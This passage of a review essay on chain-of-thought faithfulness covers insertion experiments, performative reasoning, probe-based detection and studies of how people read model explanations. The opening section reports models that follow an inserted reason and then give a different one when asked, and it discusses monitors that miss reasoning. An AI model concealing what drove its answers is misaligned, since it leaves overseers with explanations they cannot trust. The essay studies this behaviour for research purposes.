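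The researchers used 50 queries that asked for lists, such as the five greatest scientists of the 20th century. Each list had one item that the models almost always included, in this case Einstein. The researchers began the reasoning text with a sentence rejecting that item, and the model continued as if it had generated the sentence itself. The inserted reason was hatred of humans in the extreme version and pseudoscientific groups' misuse of Einstein's name in the plausible version. The researchers sampled 100 answers to each query from each of three open-weight models, without any insertion and with each version.

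All three models included the expected item more than 99% of the time without an insertion, but usually omitted it with one. The researchers then asked questions such as "Why didn't you mention Einstein in your list?" They counted a reply as disclosure only if it gave the inserted reason and presented it as the model's own.

| Model | Item still listed, extreme reason | Item still listed, plausible reason | Reason disclosed, extreme | Reason disclosed, plausible |
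|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 26.4% | 43.6% | 5.1% | 35.3% |
| Qwen3-235B | 8.1% | 7.1% | 17.9% | 70.9% |
| Qwen3-8B | 7.8% | 13.9% | 1.0% | 14.2% |

The first two columns of figures are good evidence that reasoning text can cause answers. The last two are harder to interpret because the paper is inconsistent about when the researchers asked the question. According to its method section, they asked only when the item was missing, but its results count a reply for all 30,000 lists with an insertion. This makes a large difference to DeepSeek-R1's result. With the plausible reason, the model left out the expected item only 56.4% of the time. If the 35.3% is a share of all its lists, and it disclosed the reason only for lists without the item, then it did so for about 63% of those lists.

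The same correction barely changes the results for the extreme reason, where DeepSeek-R1's rate would rise from 5.1% to at most 7%. Each model disclosed the inserted text in some replies, so the models could evidently draw on it. In one reply, a model disclosed that a private reasoning section had contained an emotional instruction to avoid Einstein. Most replies gave another reason, such as that Einstein would have overshadowed the other scientists.

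These replies come closer to showing invention than a silent hint test does, because the models were asked directly for the cause and gave a different one. But the models had also kept reasoning after the inserted sentence. If that later reasoning raised the point about overshadowing, the point may have contributed to the final list, and the reply would be incomplete rather than invented. Researchers could settle this by deleting the inserted sentence, keeping the rest of the reasoning, and checking whether Einstein returned to the list.

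Hao and colleagues also found that internal directions associated with deception and sycophancy were strongly active while models generated the unrelated explanations. This is consistent with concealment. But developers also train models not to express hatred of humans, and a model that avoids repeating such a sentence may be following that training. The higher disclosure rates for the plausible reasons are also consistent with this second explanation. Under either explanation, a developer who asked the model what had gone wrong would usually get the wrong answer.

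### Reasoning after the answer is settled

A chain of thought can mislead about timing even if every step in it is sound. Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Theater*, call reasoning performative when a model is already confident of its answer but continues to generate text as if it were still working it out. They tracked DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS-120B through their reasoning in three ways:

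- A probe, which is a small classifier trained on the model's internal activity, predicted the final answer.
- The researchers cut off the reasoning and made the model answer immediately, as Lanham and colleagues had done.
- Another language model, the monitor, read the text so far and reported which answer it had committed to, if any.

On MMLU questions, which mostly test recall, the first two methods accurately predicted the final answer from the beginning, long before the monitor could find it in the text. On the harder GPQA questions, all three started near chance and improved together. Boppana and colleagues measured the mismatch by comparing how fast the probe's and the monitor's accuracy rose over each 5% of the text. For DeepSeek-R1, the average difference was 0.417 on MMLU and 0.012 on GPQA. For GPT-OSS-120B, it was 0.435 and 0.227, so that model's text lagged behind its internal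 state even on hard questions.

One question asked what people meant by "New World Order". The probe predicted DeepSeek-R1's answer with more than 90% confidence before the reasoning began. DeepSeek-R1 then wrote that it needed to recall the term and went through the four options three times, but the probe's confidence did not change. On a question about the programming language Python, the probe at first predicted an answer that was right for Python 2. When the reasoning text reached a difference between Python 2 and Python 3, the probe's prediction changed along with the text.

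Boppana and colleagues also counted steps where the text backtracked, reconsidered or announced a realisation. These were about twice as common (0.045 against 0.020 per step) in texts where the probe's confidence fell below 90% at some point as in texts where it never did. This suggests such remarks usually express real uncertainty. But they found no consistent relation between when a remark appeared and when the probe's prediction shifted.

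"Theater" may be too strong a word for all of this. A person who strongly suspects the answer is B can still honestly check the other options. The probe shows that the answer was predictable, but some doubt may have remained. The text omits how confident the model was. Boppana and colleagues make this point with Grice's maxims. Training that rewards correct answers tends to keep reasoning relevant and supported by evidence, but gives the model little incentive to be brief or to state its conclusion as soon as it has one.

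In *When Chain of Thought Is Necessary, Language Models Struggle to Evade Monitors* (2025), Emmons and colleagues argue that reasoning text is more reliable when the task requires it, and the contrast between easy and hard questions supports this claim. If a model can't solve a problem without writing down intermediate results, those results have to appear in the text in some form. Lanham and colleagues' algebra questions fit this pattern, as do the smaller versions of DeepSeek-R1, whose answers the probe could predict accurately only later in the text. The claim would also explain part of the low scores on hint tests, because a model can adopt a professor's answer without any working.

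How reassuring this is depends on the use. Someone monitoring a model for a long, complicated plan can expect to find parts of it in the reasoning text. But a model may not need written reasoning to refuse a loan, and it never needs it to explain an answer it has already given. As models improve, fewer tasks require written reasoning. Lanham and colleagues found that on most tasks, larger models' answers depended less on their reasoning text. OpenAI reported in September 2026 that the reasoning of its flagship model, GPT-6 Astra, is harder to monitor.

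### Comparing the text with internal states

If a model's visible text can omit what drove its answer, researchers might compare that text with the model's internal computation. *Verbalising Model's Computation for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Detection* (Wang, He and colleagues, October 2026) presents a method for doing this, called VERITAS. It builds on Gurnee and colleagues' technique for finding the words that an internal state makes a model more likely to produce.

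1. The researchers collect pairs of reasoning texts on the same question, one labelled faithful and one unfaithful.
2. They divide each text into five equal parts and average the difference between the internal states for the two labels, for each part and each layer of the network.
3. They find the words whose directions best match each difference. "Provided" and "assess", for instance, were more active for faithful texts.
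4. For a new text, they measure how strongly the internal states match those words, and how the match changes across the layers and through the text.
5. A simple classifier uses these measurements to label the text as faithful or unfaithful.

The researchers scored the method by balanced accuracy, the average of its accuracy on faithful texts and its accuracy on unfaithful ones, so guessing gives 0.5. It averaged 0.749 over five sets of texts with one model's internal states and 0.737 with another's, compared with 0.655 and 0.644 for the best alternatives. It scored lower on biomedical questions, at 0.641 and 0.621. Small language models that judged the texts by reading them did little better than guessing, but a larger model might have done better.

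Wang and colleagues gave each question and its finished reasoning to two small models, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 4B, and recorded their internal states as they processed it. Other models had written most of the texts. Ten models wrote those in one benchmark, and the writers in the other included GPT-4o mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash. When the reading model differs from the writer, its states depend only on the question, the text and its own weights, so they can't contain anything that the writer computed but left out of the text. VERITAS may be good at detecting signs of unfaithfulness in a text, but these results are not evidence that it can recover a hidden cause.

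Its scores also depend on how each benchmark's texts were labelled. BonaFide counts a text as unfaithful if the model followed a misleading hint without acknowledging it, so its labels are the results of a hint test. For FaithCoT-Bench, experts labelled the texts by reading them. The experts agreed closely with each other, but Jacovi and Goldberg argued that nobody can judge faithfulness by inspecting an explanation. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* adds that such "ground-truth" labels are tied to the tasks they were built for and may not carry over to others.

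*Two Regimes of Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness* (2026) examined FaithCoT-Bench more closely. According to its subtitle, detection by automatic metrics "fails where models are wrong". The paper also found that the documented meaning of a second label, a four-value code on almost every labelled text, did not match the benchmark's data. This mismatch did not affect the basic labels.

A stricter test of VERITAS would use texts whose cause the researchers had planted, and would read the internal states of the model that wrote them. Hao and colleagues' lists would be suitable. If VERITAS could use the model's states from before it began its reply to identify which replies hid the inserted reason about Einstein, it would be detecting something that the replies don't contain.

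## Tests of how people read a model's reasoning

Even when a model's written reasoning includes what led to its answer, readers can fail to identify it. If only one of the ten sentences before an answer affected it, a reader who credits a different sentence will misunderstand an accurate text. Researchers have begun to measure how often readers make this mistake.

### Which sentence led to which

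Levy, Elyoseph and Goldberg (2025), in *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts*, tested whether people can tell which sentence in a model's reasoning influenced a later one. They treated each sentence as a step. To find out whether step sᵢ influenced a later step sⱼ, they deleted sᵢ, left everything else before sⱼ in place, and had the model generate the next step again. In symbols, sᵢ influenced sⱼ if and only if

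M(q, s₁ … sⱼ₋₁) ≉ M(q, s₁ … sⱼ₋₁ without sᵢ),

where q is the problem, M gives the model's next step, and ≉ means "does not have the same meaning as". Another language model rated the similarity of the two versions out of 10. A rating of 2 or less counted as influence and 8 or more as no influence, and the researchers set aside the cases in between. They never deleted the step immediately before sⱼ, because the model would simply have generated that step again.

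The reasoning came from DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3-32B, which had solved 15 easy school maths problems correctly. The researchers recruited 80 native English speakers with university degrees and gave each of them 50 questions. Each question showed a problem and the reasoning up to a target step, with four earlier steps marked. Exactly one of the four had influenced the target, and participants had to pick it. As a hint, they also saw how the target step would have begun without the step that influenced it.

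Participants chose correctly 29% of the time on average, compared with 25% expected from guessing. The best participant scored 48%. People with a technical background or more experience of AI did no better, and neither did those who took longer over a question.

Pooling the answers helped a little. On 25 of the 50 questions, at least half the participants chose the same step, and Levy and colleagues report that this choice was right 40% of the time (42% in their abstract). That would be 10 of the 25 questions, and someone guessing would get at least that many right about 7% of the time. Accuracy also fell as agreement rose, and a vote can't correct a mistake that most people make.

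Participants averaged 29% overall, but they scored 37.8% on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning and 20.9% on Qwen's. The Qwen score is below chance, which suggests that many readers shared the same wrong idea about those questions. However, there were only about 25 questions per model, so the choice of questions could also have produced some of the gap between the two scores.

In one question, readers had to choose which earlier step led DeepSeek-R1 to write, "Wait, is that right?" The model was working out the price of 16 glasses at $5 each, with every second glass at 60% of that price, and had already reached the correct total of $64. Readers most often chose the calculation of the discounted price, $3. The correct answer was the opening sentence, "Okay, let's see." Without that sentence, the model would have gone straight on to state the total.

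People understandably missed this influence, and it may be smaller than it looks. The researchers ran the models at temperature zero, which rules out chance variation but can also turn a tiny shift in probability into a different sentence. Suppose "Wait" had a probability of 51% and "Therefore" 49%. Deleting almost any earlier sentence might make "Therefore" the more likely word, and the test would count each sentence whose deletion did so as an influence.

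The test also misses information that the model has in two places. In another question, the target step was "Each sprint is 60 meters." The correct choice was "Hmm, let me break this down step by step," though a reader might well choose the earlier step that restated the figures in the problem. Deleting that earlier step changed nothing, presumably because the problem itself gives the distance. As with the loan applicants for whom either of two factors was enough, changing one thing at a time doesn't reveal a cause when another can produce the same effect.

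The experiment is therefore good evidence that people can't predict how deleting one sentence will affect a later one. It is weaker evidence that they misunderstand how the model reached its answer, because the later sentence can change without changing the answer. In one question, deleting a step replaced "So, 16 divided by 4 is 4" with a sentence that began working out 25% of 16, an equivalent calculation.

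### How much a step matters to the answer

Du and colleagues avoided both the near-ties and the focus on the next sentence. They sampled many continuations of the reasoning and measured a step's effect on the final answer. Let V(s) be the probability that the model ends with its original answer when it continues from the reasoning so far, s. Let Q(s, a) be the same probability once the model has added step a. The step's advantage, a term from reinforcement learning, is the difference:

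A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s).

They estimated each probability from 50 continuations. If 26 of the 50 continuations from before the step reach the original answer, and 47 of the 50 from after it do, the advantage is 0.94 − 0.52 = 0.42. This is about what they measured for the step in the geometry problem where the model found a sign error. A negative advantage means that the step made the original answer less likely. They called a step consequential if its advantage was at least 95% likely to be above 0.1 or below −0.1. Fifty continuations are too few to detect small effects, so they pooled neighbouring steps when the probability didn't seem to change between them.

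Measuring a step's advantage and deleting the step can give different results. Suppose a model working out 17 times 24 writes "17 times 4 is 68", a product it was almost certain to work out. The step has an advantage of about zero because the model was already going to reach 408. But if researchers delete the sentence, the model may have to write it again before it can add the two products, so the step counts as influential under the deletion test. Du and colleagues accept that a logically necessary step can have no advantage. Their measure identifies the steps that changed which answer the model was likely to reach, which is only one thing a reader might mean by "important".

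The researchers also gave a small model, Qwen3-1.7B, 100 accounts of moral conflicts and asked who was in the wrong. Without a cue, 58% of its responses contained a consequential step. When the prompt included a cue favouring one answer, only 15% did. In the other cued responses, no step made much difference to the answer, including any step that mentioned the cue. In a hint test, a model may therefore disclose a hint in a sentence that had no effect on its answer, because the hint in the prompt had already settled it.

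The main experiment used language models as readers, so it tests what a reasoning text contains more than what people take from it. Four Qwen models rated how much each step of a maths solution mattered. The researchers then trained versions of the same models, which they called critics, on the measured probabilities. The task was hard because only 1.8% of the steps were consequential. The score is the area under the precision–recall curve, which is 1 if a critic ranks every consequential step above all the others and about 0.02 if it ranks them at random. Even a perfect critic would score less than 1 because the advantages are estimates. The researchers found a realistic ceiling by using half of the continuations to predict the results from the other half.

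| | Responses with a wrong final answer | Responses with a correct final answer |
|---|---|---|
| Trained critics' ranking score | 0.28–0.30 | 0.065–0.10 |
| Estimated ceiling | about 0.6 | 0.51–0.64 |
| Consequential steps among the critics' top 0.5% | 55–60% | 8–16% |
| Estimated ceiling | 61–62% | 72% |

Without training, the best model scored only a ninth of the ceiling. After training, the critics' most confident choices in wrong responses were nearly as good as the data allowed, but the critics still missed most of the consequential steps in correct responses. The same contrast appeared with reasoning from a larger model and from Qwen's long "thinking" mode.

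Du and colleagues suggest that part of the contrast may be spurious. In a wrong response, the consequential step is often the one that states the final answer, apparently because the model made up an answer at the end instead of building towards it. A critic can find that sentence without understanding the rest of the response. Plain mistakes may also be easier to recognise than the insight that leads to a correct solution. In correct responses from models not using the thinking mode, steps were most often consequential when the model checked its work or dealt with uncertainty. Such steps look much alike whether or not the model finds anything. Scoring the critics again without the sentences that state an answer would show how much of the contrast comes from critics simply picking out those sentences.

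The other possibility is that the text of a correct solution contains little information about which steps mattered. The larger critics did hardly better than the smallest, which supports this view, although more training data might have helped them. If it is right, nobody could learn to pick out the important steps just by reading more carefully. Easy problems add to the difficulty, because the researchers found fewer responses with any consequential step on the school problems that Levy and colleagues had used. Levy and colleagues' participants may therefore have been looking for consequential steps in texts that had few.

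### What a rating of faithfulness measures

People can also rate a reasoning text without being tested on it. Bhambri, Biswas and Kambhampati (2025), in *Do Cognitively Interpretable Reasoning Traces Improve LLM Performance?*, compared four kinds of text that accompanied the same five questions and answers. Each question came with a list of facts about a person and asked which of them coincided in time. The texts were:

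- DeepSeek-R1's raw reasoning;
- a summary of that reasoning in under 100 words, written by GPT-4o mini;
- a post-hoc explanation, also written by GPT-4o mini;
- a "verified" trace, which an algorithm assembled from the relevant facts.

A separate group of 25 people rated each kind, from 1 for strong disagreement to 5 for strong agreement. (The paper gives the total as both 100 and 125.)

| Statement | Raw R1 reasoning | Summary | Post-hoc explanation | Verified trace |
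|---|---|---|---|---|
| I understood the model's reasoning | 3.46 | 4.55 | 4.27 | 4.56 |
| I could follow each step | 3.46 | 4.54 | 4.28 | 4.84 |
| There were no major gaps | 3.33 | 4.54 | 4.26 | 4.72 |
| The reasoning fits the facts provided | 3.34 | 4.24 | 4.29 | 4.84 |

The paper calls these figures medians, but the median of 25 or 125 whole-number ratings would be a whole number, so they are presumably averages of some kind. Either way, readers liked the raw reasoning least and found it the most mentally demanding. Yet training other models on it gave the most accurate answers for three of the four models tested. Interviews and surveys have found similar difficulties for readers. In *When the Chain Breaks* (Chen, Sritharan and colleagues, 2026), nine experienced users reviewed a reasoning text, and several complained that it was too long or that they couldn't trace its conclusions back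 to its premises.

Bhambri and colleagues used the last two statements in the table to measure faithfulness, though neither is about what produced the answer. Readers can check a text against the facts provided and notice a missing step in its argument, but they can't see the computation the text is supposed to describe. Their ratings therefore measure plausibility, which is how complete and well supported the text appears.

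The verified traces received the highest ratings on both statements, and readers also gave them 4.86 for helping them understand why the model had reached its conclusion. But an algorithm had assembled these traces from the facts, so they did not show how any language model had reached the answer. GPT-4o mini, which wrote the post-hoc explanations, had not produced the original answers either, although it was told in its prompt that it had. DeepSeek-R1 had generated only one of the four texts on its way to an answer, and readers rated that one worst for faithfulness.

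Readers also saw fewer gaps in the summary than in the original, even though a summary of under 100 words necessarily leaves out most of a long reasoning text. Readers notice a gap only if the surrounding text leads them to expect something there, and a good summary removes the passages that would create that expectation. Ratings can still help a company learn whether customers can follow its letters, but to find out whether the letters have misled them, it would have to ask questions with right and wrong answers, such as what the system would do with a different application.

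### Confident answers to what was left out

In *Comprehension Is a Double-Edged Sword*, Xuan, Small and colleagues asked questions of this sort about what explanations leave out. They recruited 200 people in Britain, most of whom knew little or nothing about machine learning. The system being explained used seven measurements, such as glucose level and body mass index (BMI), to predict whether someone was at high risk of a chronic disease. It was either a decision tree or a simple equation, so the researchers could guarantee that every explanation was accurate. Any mistake people made about the system therefore came from how they read the explanation.

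Each participant saw four kinds of explanation:

- a bar chart of how important each measurement was overall;
- a chart of how one person's result would change if two measurements changed;
- a counterfactual sentence giving new values for two measurements that would have produced a low-risk result;
- the tree or equation itself.

For each, they judged two statements to be true, false or impossible to infer. The explanation gave enough information to judge only one of the statements, so the correct answer for the other was always "cannot infer".

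When the explanation gave enough information to judge a statement true or false, 85% of people answered correctly with the two-measurement chart, 68% with the bar chart, 53% with the counterfactual and 50% with the tree or equation. When it didn't, the correct answer was that they couldn't tell. The share who gave that answer was highest with the counterfactual, at only 39%. People who wrongly called one of these statements true or false were also more confident than those who correctly said they couldn't tell.

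One of the open statements was close to Lucie's mistake. It claimed that the two measurements on the chart, BMI and glucose, were the most influential of all seven for that person. Software had picked the two at random from the measurements that had any importance. A reader who accepted the statement was assuming, as one would with a helpful speaker, that the chart showed these two because they mattered most.

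Xuan and colleagues conclude that people are more likely to read too much into explanations that are easy to understand. Their evidence is weaker than the paper's title suggests. On the open statements, counterfactuals did significantly better than the other three kinds of explanation. But the two charts did not do significantly worse than the tree or equation, even though people found the charts much easier to understand.

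The answer options could also have produced the pattern. People confused by an explanation may choose "cannot infer" for that reason alone. That choice is wrong for a statement the explanation settles and right for one it leaves open, so a confusing explanation will seem to make readers more aware of its limits. This would also explain why people who answered the open statements correctly were less confident. The researchers could check this by counting how often people chose "cannot infer" when the explanation contained the answer. Whatever the count, the charts misled many people who understood them, since a large majority answered the settled statement correctly and only a minority answered the open one correctly.

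### Faults in the text and faults in the reading

Some of these errors seem to come from the reader and others from the explanation. *Why do explanations fail?* (Bove, Laugel and colleagues, 2024) offers a typology that divides failures this way. The examples in the table apply it to Lucie's loan.

| Type of failure | Assigned to | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Misleading: the system's prediction is wrong or its explanation is unfaithful | System | The letter blames her income, which had no effect |
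| Contradictory: accurate explanations conflict | System | Two explanation programs each name a different main factor |
| Mismatch: the explanation is not of the kind the user wants | User | She asks what to change and receives a list of weights |
| Counterintuitive: the content conflicts with what an expert knows | User | A loan officer rejects a true reason because it goes against experience |
| Biased inference: a habit of thought distorts the reading | User | She finds a letter more convincing because it is longer |

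Lucie's original letter is hard to classify. It named a factor that did influence such decisions, so by a lenient standard it was faithful and not "misleading" in this sense. The remaining category is biased inference, which would make the error hers. But she drew the conclusion a typical applicant would draw, and the bank could have prevented it with one more sentence. Bove and colleagues acknowledge that some failures come from a poor fit between the system and its users, with no defect in either. For the errors in these experiments, asking what would have prevented them is more useful than classifying them.

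Readers can't reliably tell from the text which step mattered if the text doesn't contain that information, and the critics' results suggest that it often doesn't for correct solutions. In wrong solutions, trained critics could find some of the consequential steps, so people might learn to find them too. Nobody has yet given human readers that task, and the participants who scored 29% were tested on a different measure of influence. If reasoning text is stored state for the model's later steps, as Levy and Elyoseph argued in another paper, people may need to see the results of an intervention alongside the text to read it correctly.

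Reading an omission as a denial is different, because a writer can usually prevent it. The chart of BMI and glucose could have included a note saying that software had picked the two measurements at random. Kasmirli's standard is what a typical audience would understand, so the chart is at fault if most readers think it shows the two main factors. If the chart includes the note and a reader ignores it, the reader is at fault.

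The third error is to attribute human motives to the system. Bove and colleagues cite research showing that people assign human-like traits to artificial agents and expect explanations in the terms they would use for a person. None of the four experiments measured this directly. In the question about the glasses, people who chose the discount calculation may have imagined someone becoming uneasy about a sum, or they may only have misjudged which step was involved. Treating "Wait" as a sign of uncertainty also isn't always a mistake, since Boppana and colleagues found such remarks more often where the model's internal confidence had dropped.

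Researchers could separate the two by showing everyone the same reasoning and telling half that a student wrote it. If both groups gave the same reason for the writer stopping to check, they would be reading the model as they read a person. Developers would then be partly responsible, because their training can make phrases such as "Hmm" and "Wait" more or less common. An explanation that leads readers to attribute motives the system doesn't have also fails the second half of aligned faithfulness, even if every cause it includes is real.

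All three human studies used paid online participants. Levy and colleagues offered bonuses for high scores, but no participant was personally affected by a decision that the text explained. An auditor who reads reasoning texts every week may have learned to distrust "Okay, let me think", and a refused applicant may read a decision letter more carefully than a participant paid £11 an hour. The tasks were also simple: school sums, questions about dates and a seven-factor risk score. Participants could follow the content of the reasoning on such easy problems, but a model needs written reasoning least on these problems.

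The reasoning texts came from DeepSeek-R1 and from small or older Qwen models, except in the study by Xuan and colleagues, which used no language model. DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen differed greatly in the first experiment, so one model's figure may not apply to another. Many chatbot users see only a summary of the reasoning. Participants in Bhambri and colleagues' study found summaries much easier to follow than the full reasoning, but were not asked to identify what the summaries left out.

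## Tests of whether explanations help people predict the system

Researchers can also test an explanation by having readers use it to make predictions. An explanation has counterfactual simulatability to the extent that it lets a reader predict the system's answers to changed inputs. The usual test has two phases:

1. The reader sees an input, the system's answer and a changed version of the input, and predicts how the system will answer the changed version.
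2. The reader sees all this again, together with the system's explanation of its original answer, and makes a new prediction.

The researchers then run the system on the changed inputs and calculate

gain = accuracy with the explanation − accuracy without it.

People can often predict a system fairly well without any explanation, so accuracy in the second phase alone would overstate how much the explanation helped. If accuracy falls from the first phase to the second, the explanation misled them.

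### Predicting the bank's decisions

Suppose a reader sees the files of the 100 refused applicants who resemble Lucie. The bank prepares two changed versions of each file, one with a longer credit history and one with a different postcode. As before, the system approves 20 of the 100 with longer histories and 60 of the 100 with different postcodes.

A reader with no explanation knows only that the system refused everyone, and might predict "declined" every time. That is right for 80 of the files with longer histories and 40 of those with different postcodes, or 120 out of 200. Another reader has the letter with the explanation "because your credit history is short" and takes this to be the sole reason. She predicts approval whenever the history is longer and refusal whenever only the postcode has changed, so she is right for 20 files in the first group and 40 in the second, or 60 out of 200.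 The letter has lowered accuracy from 60% to 30%, although the length of the credit history does influence the system.

| Reason in the letter | Prediction for a longer history | Prediction for a different postcode | Correct out of 200 | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No letter | Declined | Declined | 120 | – |
| Short credit history | Approved | Declined | 60 | −30 |
| Low income (false) | Declined | Declined | 120 | 0 |
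| Postcode | Declined | Approved | 140 | +10 |
| Both factors, with their figures | Declined | Approved | 140 | +10 |

The false letter about income does better than the true one about credit history only because the test didn't include changes to income. Suppose the bank adds 100 files with higher incomes, and the system still declines them all. A reader with no letter now predicts 220 of the 300 decisions correctly, compared with 160 for a reader of the credit history letter and 120 for a reader of the income letter. The true letter lowers accuracy by 20 percentage points and the false one by 33. An explanation's score therefore depends on which changes the researchers try, just as its faithfulness did.

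The score also depends on the reader. Someone who took "because" to introduce one factor among several might still predict "declined" for every file, and the same letter would then have a gain of zero. The bank can't tell from a poor score whether its letter was false or people read too much into it.

### From eagles to penguins

*Do Models Explain Themselves?* (Chen, Zhong and colleagues, 2023) applied this kind of test to explanations that language models write in ordinary prose. In the paper's example, a model's explanation for why eagles can fly is that all birds can fly. A reader would then expect it to answer that penguins can fly. If it answers that they can't, the explanation has given the reader a wrong idea of how the model answers such questions.

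They found a real case with GPT-4. Asked whether it was hard to get a BLT, a sandwich containing bacon, in Casablanca, the model said yes and explained that people in Morocco don't commonly eat pork for religious reasons. Asked whether it was hard to find pork belly there, it said no. The explanation for the first answer was coherent and factually correct, so someone checking only that explanation would have found nothing wrong.

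For each explanation, Chen and colleagues had language models generate follow-up questions. People then judged whether the explanation implied an answer to each question, and the researchers discarded the questions where it didn't. They calculated two scores from the rest:

- Precision is the share of questions on which the implied answer matched the model's actual answer.
- Generality is 1 minus the average similarity between the questions, so it is higher when an explanation applies to more varied cases.

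Both scores are needed because an explanation that implies very little is rarely wrong. For example, readers can infer the answers to fewer questions from "Muslims do not consume pork" than from "Humans do not consume meat".

Precision was about 80% for yes-or-no questions, and reasoning written before the answer did not score substantially higher than explanations written afterwards. To check that the measure could detect bad explanations, the researchers made a model justify the answer it had not chosen, and precision fell from 83.4% to 38.2%. Precision did not correlate with plausibility, so training a model on people's approval of its explanations might not make those explanations more useful for predicting its answers.

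The 80% is hard to interpret without a first phase, because if the models usually gave the same answer to both the original question and the follow-up, a reader who ignored the explanation and repeated the first answer would also have scored well. The test can also penalise a model for not sharing the reader's beliefs. Chen and colleagues told people to use their own common knowledge where the explanation was silent. If a model explains that omnivores can use chopsticks, people will expect it to say that pigs can. A model that doesn't class pigs as omnivores will say they can't, and the test counts that answer as an error even though it is consistent with the explanation.

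### Small gains in accuracy and large gains in confidence

*Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (Hong and Roth, January 2026) included the missing first phase. It used general knowledge questions, such as whether Aristotle used a laptop. Hong and Roth wrote four kinds of follow-up question, each designed to vary something Grice's maxims govern, such as how much information the question gives. GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 3.3 generated three more sets of follow-up questions.

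In the human part of the study, 28 volunteers predicted GPT-4's answers. There were 50 original questions, each with seven variants. The table gives the share of correct predictions for each kind of variant.

| How the question changed | Example | Without explanation | With explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assumption reversed | A visit by the king of France becomes a visit by a president, if France had no king | 36% | 40% |
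| Word replaced | Outrunning a car becomes outrunning a sports car | 76% | 80% |
| Quantity changed | "Do all birds fly?" becomes "Do some birds fly?" | 82% | 84% |
| Context added | An animal that might be a pet turns out to be a large wild tiger | 76% | 82% |
| Written by GPT-3.5 | | 56% | 54% |
| Written by GPT-4 | | 46% | 47% |
| Written by Llama 3.3 | | 58% | 58% |

Overall accuracy rose from 61.4% to 63.4%, or about 14 more correct predictions in 700, which is small enough to be due to chance. Average confidence rose much more, from 3.21 to 4.38 out of 5. Some of that increase may have come from considering the same question a second time. Researchers could measure this effect by having people predict twice without an explanation. If the explanations caused most of the increase, they made people much more confident in their predictions but not much more accurate.

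The volunteers' comments suggest when an explanation is useful. One explanation mentioned a programme that gives free or cheaper school lunches to eligible students, and a volunteer applied that eligibility requirement to a question about whether American students are guaranteed lunch. Another explanation compared mail carriers with people in more dangerous jobs, and a volunteer concluded that GPT-4 would call police work dangerous. Hong and Roth give the second case as an example of a persuasive detail that did not determine the model's answer and could turn a correct prediction into a wrong one.

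Language models used in place of the volunteers gained far more from the explanations. When a weaker model made the predictions, the average gain was 0.302 (about 30 percentage points) from chains of thought and 0.315 from post-hoc explanations. When a stronger model made them, the gains were 0.149 and 0.156, partly because it was already more accurate without explanations.

These gains probably overstate how much the explanations would help people. Without an explanation, the weaker predictor was right only 40.5% of the time on questions with added context, which is worse than tossing a coin. It could decline to guess if it decided it couldn't infer an answer, and declining seems to have counted as an error. If so, an explanation could raise its score just by making it willing to guess, whereas the volunteers always had to guess. The language model and the volunteers also made the same prediction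 only about 60% of the time. Even the human result may not apply to current systems, because Hong and Roth studied answers from old models, including GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023.

### Information about the model and information about the task

An explanation can help a reader predict a system's answer without containing any information about the system. If it points out an important fact in the question, the reader may answer a changed version of the question better and assume that the system will give the same answer.

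*Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (Hong and Roth, June 2026) compared models' own explanations with feature attributions, which identify the parts of an input that most influenced the answer. Software found those parts by altering the input and measuring the effect. Three models with seven or eight billion parameters answered questions about Wikipedia passages. GPT-5 mini then predicted their answers to other questions about the same passages, using 1,204 pairs of questions. The table gives the gain in exactly correct predictions, in percentage points.

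| What the predictor received | Llama 3 | Mistral | Qwen2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chain of thought | 24.0 | 18.4 | 22.3 |
| The most influential sentence | 16.9 | 9.9 | 14.7 |
| That sentence and its most influential word | 8.9 | 8.1 | 8.8 |
| Post-hoc explanation | 3.2 | 2.8 | 4.5 |
| The attribution, rewritten fluently by a language model | 1.7 | 2.2 | 2.4 |
| The most influential word | −0.3 | −1.1 | 0.6 |

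The rewritten attributions read better than the fixed-template sentences but were much less useful. Chains of thought did best by a wide margin, although they had shown no advantage over post-hoc explanations in January. They probably did best because a model that reasons through a passage writes down facts that also bear on other questions about it. In one chain of thought, for example, the model wrote that the passage mentioned an Office of Western Medicine but no Office of Eastern Medicine. This helped the predictor recognize that a question about when the Eastern office was founded had no answer, but any careful reader of the passage could have provided the same help.

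To separate the two kinds of information, Hong and Roth used one model's reasoning to predict a different model's answers. Llama's reasoning improved predictions of Llama's own answers by 24.0 points and predictions of the other models' answers by 18.2 points on average. About three quarters of the gain therefore came from information useful for predicting any of the models.

A similar control changes how to interpret the most favourable result so far. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* asked 18 models for yes-or-no judgements about real or realistic cases, such as whether a patient had heart disease or an employee would soon leave a company. It paired each case with another from the same dataset that differed in at most two features, which kept the changes realistic. Five other language models predicted the 18 models' answers across 7,000 pairs of cases.

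Every model's explanations helped, by between 3.8 and 10.8 percentage points. Since a predictor that is already accurate has little room to improve, the researchers also divided the gain by the largest gain possible:

normalised gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) ÷ (1 − accuracy without).

Lucie's letter about her credit history has a normalised gain of (0.3 − 0.6) ÷ (1 − 0.6) = −0.75, and the letter with both figures has a gain of 0.25. The 18 models scored between 0.11 and 0.365, so the best model's explanations removed about a third of the predictors' errors.

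The researchers then replaced each explanation with one from a model in another family that had given the same answer.

| Models explained | Normalised gain, own explanation | Normalised gain, another model's explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 | 0.342 | 0.312 |
| Gemma 3 | 0.350 | 0.332 |
| GPT-5 | 0.359 | 0.317 |
| Claude 4.5 | 0.302 | 0.280 |
| Gemini 3 | 0.329 | 0.302 |

In every model family, a model's own explanations helped prediction more than explanations written by another model. The researchers treat this as evidence that models have privileged access to information about themselves. But roughly nine tenths of the gain remained when another model wrote the explanation, so most of the benefit evidently came from reasons that any capable model could give for the same answer.

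Even the remaining tenth could come from a model's general habits rather than from examining how it reached a particular answer. A model that generally treats age as important will tend to mention age when explaining any diagnosis and to rely on age when making one. To test this, researchers could have each model explain another model's answer without telling it whose answer it was. If those explanations still predicted the explaining model's own behaviour unusually well, general habits would account for the advantage.

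### When the average hides a misleading explanation

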